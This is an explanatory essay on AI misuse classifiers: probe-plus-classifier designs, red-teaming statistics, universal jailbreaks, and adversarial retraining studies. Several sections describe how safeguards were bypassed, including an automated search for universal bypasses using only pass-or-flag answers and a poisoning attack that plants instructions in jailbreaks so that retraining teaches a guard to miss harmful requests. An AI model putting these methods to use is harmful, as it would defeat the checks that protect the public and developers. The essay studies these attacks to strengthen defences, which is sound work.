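Per query, testers found less than half as many vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier as in the old pair. But they found only 15 in total, so the difference could be chance. If both designs were equally vulnerable and each discovery were independent, testers would find two or fewer of the 15 in the exchange classifier about 25% of the time. Testers also found only one universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, compared with four against the old pair, after an average of 27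 hours.

The final design's first stage is a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations Claude already computes as it writes. It multiplies the activations from all layers by learned weights and adds them up to get a number z for each token. For a 27-billion-parameter open model, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

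Training the probe raises the same difficulty as training the output classifier, since a harmful answer can have a harmless opening. Cunningham and colleagues average z over 16 tokens and give each position a weight in the loss:

weight at t = e^z(t) / (sum of e^z over all positions)

If the average is −4 in the opening and 2 in the harmful part, a token in the harmful part counts about 400 (e^6) times as much as one in the opening, so training barely penalizes the probe for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless answer, a confident false alarm gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages it.

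The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their results:

z(final) = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, or a score of 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, the exchange would go through, although the probe alone would have stopped it.

Combining a probe with a small classifier worked better here than combining guard models did in Karne's tests. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the pair let fewer attacks through than either did alone at the same refusal rate. Their errors were also less alike than those of two ordinary classifiers. The team chose the weights for combining them using the test data, but equal weights did almost as well.

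Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also states that a model's internal state is much harder to manipulate than its output. Karne's results give some reason to doubt this, because softer wording considerably lowered the harm readings that classifiers took from Gemma's internal state. Those classifiers had much simpler training than Anthropic's probe, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

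### Refusals, cost and remaining weaknesses

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop from the earlier 0.38%, but that figure came from a small sample and a classifier that covered only chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own version of the old design, and the final system's result is a drop of 32% from that rate. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

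The 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four designs. The final system uses about 1/29 as much compute as the original pair. Anthropic estimates that it uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

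### Unlisted substances and new attack styles

The written list defines chemical harm by class, so it covers every Schedule 1 chemical, including any that the generated examples don't mention. The classifier could recognize those chemicals from what its language model learned in pretraining, but neither paper reports a test of this. Researchers could remove every example about several of the chemicals, retrain the classifier and compare its detection rate on them with the original classifier's. To test a dangerous substance outside the listed classes, they would first have to decide what the policy requires.

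Sharma and colleagues trained the chemical classifier not to extrapolate to other harm domains by labeling requests about bombs or phishing "harmless". They got the best results by starting from a language model without safety training. They suspect that safety training teaches a model a definition of harm that conflicts with the written list. A similar conflict arose when the classifier trained only on cyberattacks flagged chemical harm under a narrow prompt.

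False positives suggest that the classifiers did not separate ordinary from dangerous chemistry very precisely. The 2025 classifiers flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those from GPQA, which are much harder. Larger classifiers flagged fewer such questions while catching the same share of jailbreaks, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the false positives to the classifiers' limited ability. The classifiers may also have learned to treat advanced technical language as a sign of harm. Many of the permitted chemistry topics are everyday or school subjects, so such language may have predicted the label "harmful" in the training data. Adding harmless graduate-level questions to that data and retraining would test this explanation.

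The evidence on attack styles is better. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, and they report that the guarded system refused over 95% of them. The input classifier did somewhat worse on unfamiliar techniques than on familiar ones, though the gap was smaller for larger classifiers. The output classifier did better on the unfamiliar techniques, but the answers they produced were not necessarily new to it. Some of the techniques also made Claude's answers worse, which may have made the answers look suspicious.

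All these attempts used the same ten questions, so they test how well the classifiers generalize to new styles but not to new subjects. The researchers also chose which techniques the rate covers, whereas an attacker can keep looking for one of the few that work, as the winners of the public challenge did.

### The value of a failed search

The low number of vulnerabilities found in 198,000 attempts is limited evidence that the final system is more robust than the earlier designs. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage design before it, testers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, and they would find one or none about 48% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the original pair, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. These figures assume that each attempt has the same independent chance of success, which isn't true when people refine an attack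 for 30 hours. The testing also changed between designs, with four of the eight questions replaced and higher rewards for universal jailbreaks.

Tests of the two-stage design show that a search can miss universal jailbreaks that exist. The design's bounty program found none in 569,000 queries, but expert red-teamers outside the program found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

A short calculation shows how much a failed search should change someone's mind. If a search finds a universal jailbreak in a vulnerable system with probability d, and never finds one in a sound system, a failed search multiplies the odds that the system is sound by

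1 / (1 − d)

Four versions are known to have had a universal jailbreak, and public challenges and bounty programs found one in three of them, missing only those in the two-stage design. If we therefore take d, the chance that a search finds a universal jailbreak when one exists, to be 0.75, a failed search multiplies the odds that a version has none by four. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 20, because earlier versions had usually been jailbroken, would end with 4 to 20, a probability of about 17%. The true d is probably lower, because the four exclude any version whose universal jailbreaks nobody has found.

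*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., February 2026) reported that an automated search by the UK AI Security Institute had found universal bypasses using only the classifiers' pass-or-flag answers. The search targeted the version guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 27, 2025, a few days before the final system's trial began. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later tested the same kind of search against the latest deployed classifier. Between 92 and 100% of attempts on 25 harmful biology prompts got past it, depending on which of three Claude models it protected, and the models lost less than 5% of their capability. The earlier finding that bypasses make a model much less capable therefore doesn't hold for all bypasses.

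UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that Anthropic has since added countermeasures. It also recommends monitoring many interactions together, because the search triggers a large number of flags before it succeeds. This would again widen what the defense covers, from a single exchange to patterns across many exchanges.

The focus on universal jailbreaks leaves out some serious failures. An attack that gets the model to answer six of eight questions is not universal, but an attacker could combine it with another that gets answers to the remaining two. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

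### Use in 2026

Red teaming a classifier also can't show whether it is switched on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors until April 2026. A smaller software fault in the 2025 prototype sometimes let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One participant's report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues found the fault.

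The 0.05% refusal rate doesn't carry over to newer models with broader policies. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the filters, though it no longer does. The filters were arguably applying the rule correctly, but the rule was too broad.

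Anthropic also made flags less disruptive for users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes how an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry in place of Fable 5. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well the classifier blocks unknown techniques.

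*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., October 2026) describes a further check, in which Claude assesses the safety of the whole conversation after each of its answers. Since June, this check has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. At a 1% false-positive rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated most urgent. These percentages measure agreement with that classifier, so they leave out any harm it missed.

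## Retraining classifiers on the failures found

When testers find texts that a classifier gets wrong, developers usually label them correctly, add them to the training data and retrain. Researchers call this adversarial training. Developers can also switch off the components that carry a shortcut, as Feng and colleagues did with refusals, or let the classifier read more of the conversation, as Anthropic did. A retrained classifier will nearly always get the added texts right. It is harder to establish whether retraining also fixed other errors with the same cause.

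### Offensive messages in 2019

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger but that a BERT classifier would not flag. The classifier had been trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. After every 1,000 successful messages, the team retrained it, and the next messages had to fool both the newest version and the original. Workers could score up to five points, with two attempts at each. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

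For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without a classifier to fool. The table gives F1 for detecting offensive text.

| Training data added | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Messages written to fool a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 (by design) |
| 3,000 ordinary messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| 3,000 messages written to fool a classifier | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

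The adversarial messages contained kinds of abuse that were rare in the ordinary ones. Less than 3% of the adversarial messages contained profanity, compared with 18% of the ordinary messages, and they used more negation and figurative language. But the classifier trained on the adversarial messages did worse on Wikipedia comments. Although it caught slightly more of the offensive comments (86% instead of 82%), its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 3.5% of harmless comments, up from 1.4%.

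The design may also have given the retrained classifiers a shortcut. All the added harmless messages came from a collection of friendly small talk, and all the added offensive ones came from crowdworkers, so any difference in style between the two sources predicted the label. Both retrained versions had this shortcut equally available, so it doesn't explain why adversarial messages helped more than ordinary ones on the hardest test.

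In a fourth round, the workers replied to part of a conversation, and their average score rose again, to 2.89. The classifier read only the reply, and a reply that looks harmless alone can be insulting after certain remarks. Dinan and colleagues then collected 3,000 such replies for retraining. A version that read only the reply reached an F1 of 59.0, while one that also read the conversation reached 66.4.

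### Four rounds of hate speech

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, used 20 trained annotators instead of casual crowdworkers. The annotators wrote 41,255 entries over four rounds. The starting classifier was a RoBERTa model trained on 468,928 texts from 11 existing datasets. It misclassified 54.7% of the first-round entries. After retraining, the error rates in the later rounds were 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7%.

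These shares are an uncertain measure of progress. From the second round on, half the entries were minimal edits that reversed the correct label, for example by changing the target of an insult from an ethnic group to "the local council". The annotators wrote these edits without seeing the classifier's predictions, which probably made the edits less likely to fool it. But the annotators also became more skilled with practice, which would have raised the shares.

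Testing every version on the same texts is more informative. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text on test entries from each round.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| With round 1 added | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| With rounds 1 and 2 added | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
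| With rounds 1 to 3 added | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Adding the first round's data to the training set doubled the classifier's score on that round's test entries. It helped somewhat on the second round's entries but not on the third's or fourth's. Adding the second round's data raised the scores on the third and fourth rounds by about 14 points each, although the classifier had not trained on any examples from those rounds.

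In the first round, the annotators attacked however they liked, and 65% of their entries were hateful. In the second, they worked from a list of 22 kinds of difficult text, hateful and harmless entries were balanced, and half of the entries were minimal edits. Vidgen and colleagues also gave the second round's data much more weight in training. The weighting can't fully explain the improvement, because a classifier trained only on the second round scored 77.4 and 74.9 on the last two rounds, while one trained only on the first scored 47.7 and 52.4. But the later rounds also contained minimal edits, so part of the transfer may have come from their similar format.

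The first retraining also made the classifier flag too much harmless text. On HateCheck, it caught 91% of the hateful sentences but passed only 67% of the harmless ones, a smaller share than before. The final version caught 95% of the hateful sentences and passed 93% of the harmless ones, and overall accuracy rose from 60% to 95% over the project. That rise probably overstates the improvement, because the list of difficult kinds of text targeted many of the same weaknesses as HateCheck.

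The annotators' habits affected the results too. Some wrote many entries from a single template, changing only the group they named. This made the entries easy to learn, so the team banned templates. Performance also dropped substantially on entries from annotators whose work was not in the training data. After that, about half of each test set came from such annotators.

### Injuries in stories

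Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to make failures extremely rare. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, trained a classifier to block any sentence that would add an injury to a story written by a language model. They started with 166,210 labeled story excerpts and added three kinds of failures:

- 1,492 examples came from contractors who attacked the classifier by hand.
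- 12,514 were GPT-3 paraphrases of these examples, of which the team kept only those the classifier passed.
- 4,904 came from contractors who used a rewriting tool.

The tool uses the classifier's gradient to highlight the words that most affect the score, and suggests plausible replacements in order of how much they lower it. The contractor still has to check that the edited text describes an injury. The researchers removed an ordinary example for every one they added, so any improvement came from the kind of data rather than the amount.

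| Classifier | Time per failure, by hand | Time per failure, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three additions | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

After retraining, a contractor with the tool would find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day instead of 37. Most of the remaining failures also fooled earlier versions of the classifier, so retraining had not created them.

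The failures that contractors found also became milder. The worst in a sample of ten against the original classifier involved a character who had lost a hand, while the worst against the final one was a sentence implying that a character's father had died earlier. However, researchers on the team used the same tool with different tactics and found failures with direct injuries. The longer times therefore show that the classifier had become more resistant to these contractors' methods, but other attackers might be less affected.

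Adversarial training had no visible effect on ordinary text. Among 2,447 ordinary sentences with injuries, each version of the classifier missed two or three. With so few misses, the test couldn't have detected even a halving of the error rate. Misses were rare largely because the threshold was very strict. The classifier flagged any sentence with a score above about 0.002, which blocked around a quarter of harmless sentences. This is acceptable for a story generator, which can write another sentence, but most chatbots couldn't refuse a quarter of ordinary requests.

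### One round and twenty rounds

Two studies of reading tasks give better-controlled evidence on whether adversarial data helps with ordinary text, though neither involves a safety classifier. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to two groups that wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. One group could earn a bonus for fooling a model, and the other worked without a model. The researchers then trained new models on each group's questions, using the same number from each.

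The table gives BERT's percentage of exactly correct answers after training on about 11,300 questions. SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia articles, BioASQ covers biomedical research, and the last column uses questions that other researchers collected by trying to fool BERT.

| Training questions | SQuAD | BioASQ | Questions written to fool BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 56.4 | 35.1 | 14.0 |
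| Written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 51.9 | 30.3 | 16.4 |
| Written to fool BERT, successful ones only | 42.6 | 23.5 | 14.6 |

BERT did significantly better on nine of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on adversarial ones. Training on adversarial questions helped mainly on other adversarial questions. The gain was larger for RoBERTa, which rose from 20.0% to about 31% on one adversarial set.

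The workers' incentives explain some of the damage. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus learned not to ask for them. Questions beginning with "when" made up 13% of the ordinary questions but 4% of those that fooled BERT. Searching for a safety classifier's failures could distort its training data in the same way. If the classifier already catches plain threats, the search will find hardly any that it misses, and training only on the failures found would give it few examples of plain threats.

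The difference between the bottom two rows suggests that keeping the failed attacks as well is an easy improvement. These are examples of similar text that the model already handles correctly. Adding 23,100 original training questions to every version also helped, shrinking the gap on BioASQ between ordinary and successful adversarial questions from 11.6 to 7.1 percentage points.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, studied what happens when the attacks continue for much longer. The model had to decide whether a sentence follows from a passage. Using only ten passages, workers wrote 550 sentences in each of 20 rounds to try to fool the model, which was retrained after every round. Other workers wrote the same number of sentences against a model that never changed, or with no model. The test used about 1,000 sentences on the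 same passages. The researchers wrote most of these sentences themselves, without trying to fool any model.

For the first four rounds, training on ordinary sentences produced the most accurate model. By the twentieth round, the model trained on attacks against the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. The attack-trained model reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. Its training sentences were more varied and contained fewer clues to the label. A model given only the sentences, without the passages, predicted the label correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary sentences.

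The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round, and ordinary data also gave better results in the early rounds of Wallace and colleagues' longer study. Wallace and colleagues kept the unsuccessful attacks, which had worked better in the question-answering study. They also tested on the same passages they had trained on, with about 700 training sentences per passage. On two outside datasets, none of their models trained for 20 rounds clearly beat the starting model. Many rounds can therefore cover a narrow area well, but neither study shows that the improvement extends far beyond it.

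### Generating variants of a few jailbreaks

Collecting thousands of failures by hand takes weeks or months, and attackers can use a new jailbreak the day they find it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a faster approach. When someone notices a successful jailbreak, a language model summarizes its strategy and writes new prompts that apply that strategy to other harmful requests. The developer then retrains the guard on these prompts, mixed with an equal number of ordinary messages.

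Peng and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to protect three chatbots and attacked them with six jailbreak strategies, including role-play, ciphers and long conversations that gradually become harmful. The language model made about 1,000 attempts to generate variants for each strategy. After retraining, the researchers adjusted the guard's threshold so the system refused about as many ordinary messages as before.

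With only one observed example of each strategy, retraining reduced the success rate of further attacks by 99.6%. It reduced the success rate of modified versions of the strategies, such as a cipher attack with a different code, by 93.6%. Training on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks left an average success rate of 12%, compared with 1.3% when the training data also included generated variants.

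The researchers also tried a superficial fix, in which a language model wrote text-matching patterns to block each jailbreak and its variants. The patterns blocked the original strategies nearly as well as retraining did, but were noticeably worse at blocking the modified versions. Retraining therefore taught the guard more than particular strings. But every modified attack still belonged to one of the six strategies in the training data, so the 93.6% is weak evidence of how the guard would handle a seventh.

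The evidence on false positives is also limited. Refusals of ordinary messages rose only slightly, but the training and test messages both came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues point out that the guard may simply have adapted to that collection. Some of the generated "jailbreaks" were harmless. One asked how to use household items to build a device that would warn a community of an emergency. Labeling such requests as attacks could teach a guard to flag innocent requests with similar framing.

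Retraining also can't prevent harm done before someone notices the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues consider the approach better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to cases where a single answer can cause great damage.

### Poisoned retraining data

Attackers can influence the training data of a system that learns from observed attacks. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the Rapid Response approach in its safeguards. The paper shows that an attacker could plant instructions in a working jailbreak to make the variant-writing model produce text of the attacker's choosing. The pipeline then labeled that text as an attack and trained the classifier on it. Eighteen manipulated jailbreaks were enough to poison up to 1% of a training set of 6,000 texts.

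The attack could make guards flag harmless text with almost any feature. One poisoned guard flagged every harmless exam question written in JSON, but at most 8% of the same questions in other formats. Another flagged 98% of harmless questions about professional law. Unpoisoned guards flagged almost none of these questions.

Huang and colleagues also caused false negatives, although they controlled only examples labeled as attacks. They made those examples resemble ordinary messages that lacked one harmless concept. The guard learned to associate that concept with safety and missed up to 96% of harmful requests that included it. The refusal shortcut may have arisen in a similar way.

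Ordinary checks can easily miss such shortcuts. The poisoned guards were at least 90% accurate on validation examples of each type of jailbreak. The overall false-positive rate is not much help either, because if JSON questions made up 0.1% of traffic, flagging all of them would raise it by only 0.1 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues tested two defenses. The first, a language model that screened incoming jailbreaks for hidden instructions, missed about 10% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. The second replaced the variant-writing model with one trained to resist such instructions, which reduced false positives on law questions from 98% to 0%. The researchers used fixed templates for their attacks, so they expect attackers who adapt to the new model to do better.

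### A repaired rule or a memorized patch

A retrained classifier has memorized a patch if it handles the failures it was trained on, and perhaps close variants, but still makes the same kind of mistake elsewhere. It has learned a repaired rule if it no longer relies on whatever caused the failures. Evaluators can distinguish the two by leaving whole families of failures out of the retraining data and testing on those, but not by testing on more examples of the failures used in retraining.

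Suppose a search finds 200 harmful requests that a classifier fails to flag. Testers sort them by suspected trigger into ten families of 20, such as requests with an added apology, requests framed as homework and requests in legal language. The developers add eight families (160 requests) to the training data and keep the other two for testing. As a control, they also retrain the classifier from a different random starting point without adding any failures. If each failure took 13 minutes to find, as it did with the Redwood tool, the search took about 43 hours, so the same testers spend another 43 hours attacking each retrained version with the same tools.

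The table shows invented results for the control and three possible outcomes of the retraining, with the threshold unchanged.

| Measure | Control | Memorized patch | Repaired rule | Flags more of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests from the eight training families caught | 32 of 160 | 156 of 160 | 150 of 160 | 150 of 160 |
| Requests from the two other families caught | 8 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
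| New failures found in 43 hours | 195 | 185 | 100 | 105 |
| Ordinary harmless messages flagged | 100 of 10,000 | 100 of 10,000 | 110 of 10,000 | 600 of 10,000 |

The control is necessary because the search selected requests that the old guard missed. The old guard would catch none of the 200, so even a change in the random starting weights would look like progress. Here the control catches 20% of them, and the memorized patch does hardly better on the two families left out.

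The fresh search shows whether attackers can simply switch to another trigger, which replaying the original 200 requests couldn't show. Against the memorized patch, testers find 185 failures instead of 195, a difference well within what chance could produce. Against the repaired rule, they find 100, so each failure takes 26 minutes to find instead of 13. The testers should also be free to try new kinds of attack, since Dinan and colleagues' workers scored better again once they could use the context of a conversation.

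The last guard does as well as the repaired one on the two families left out, but it flags six times as many harmless messages as the control (last column). For a fair comparison, the developers should reset every version's threshold so that each flags 100 of the 10,000 harmless messages, then repeat the other measurements. Much of the last guard's apparent gain would probably disappear. The harmless messages should include some with the same triggers, such as innocent homework questions. Otherwise the test could miss a guard that has learned to flag homework. Karne's matched wording reduced this kind of side effect. Any gibberish the search finds would need its own label, such as "neither".

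Two families are too few for a firm conclusion. If retraining had no effect, each family would have about an even chance of doing better than the control, so both would do better about a quarter of the time, even with 20 requests in each. Retraining five times, with a different pair left out each time, gives a result for all ten families. The chance that all ten would do better than the control by luck is about one in 1,000, or somewhat more because the five guards share most of their training data.

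The result also depends on how testers draw the families. If "homework" is in the training data and "exam preparation" is in the test, success may show only that the two are similar. Requests by the same person can also share a style, so it is safer to leave some attackers' requests out of the training data as well, as Vidgen and colleagues did. For Rapid Response, the equivalent test would leave one of the six jailbreak strategies out of the retraining, then repeat this for each of the other five.

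A counterfactual test on the two families left out gives more direct evidence about the rule. Suppose a request scores 0.3 with its trigger and 0.9 without it. The log-odds are −0.85 and 2.20, a gap of 3.05. If retraining only makes the guard flag more of everything, it might add 1.5 to both log-odds, which raises the scores to 0.66 and 0.98 but leaves the gap unchanged. If the scores after retraining are instead 0.8 and 0.9, the gap has shrunk to 0.81, so the trigger has lost most of its effect.
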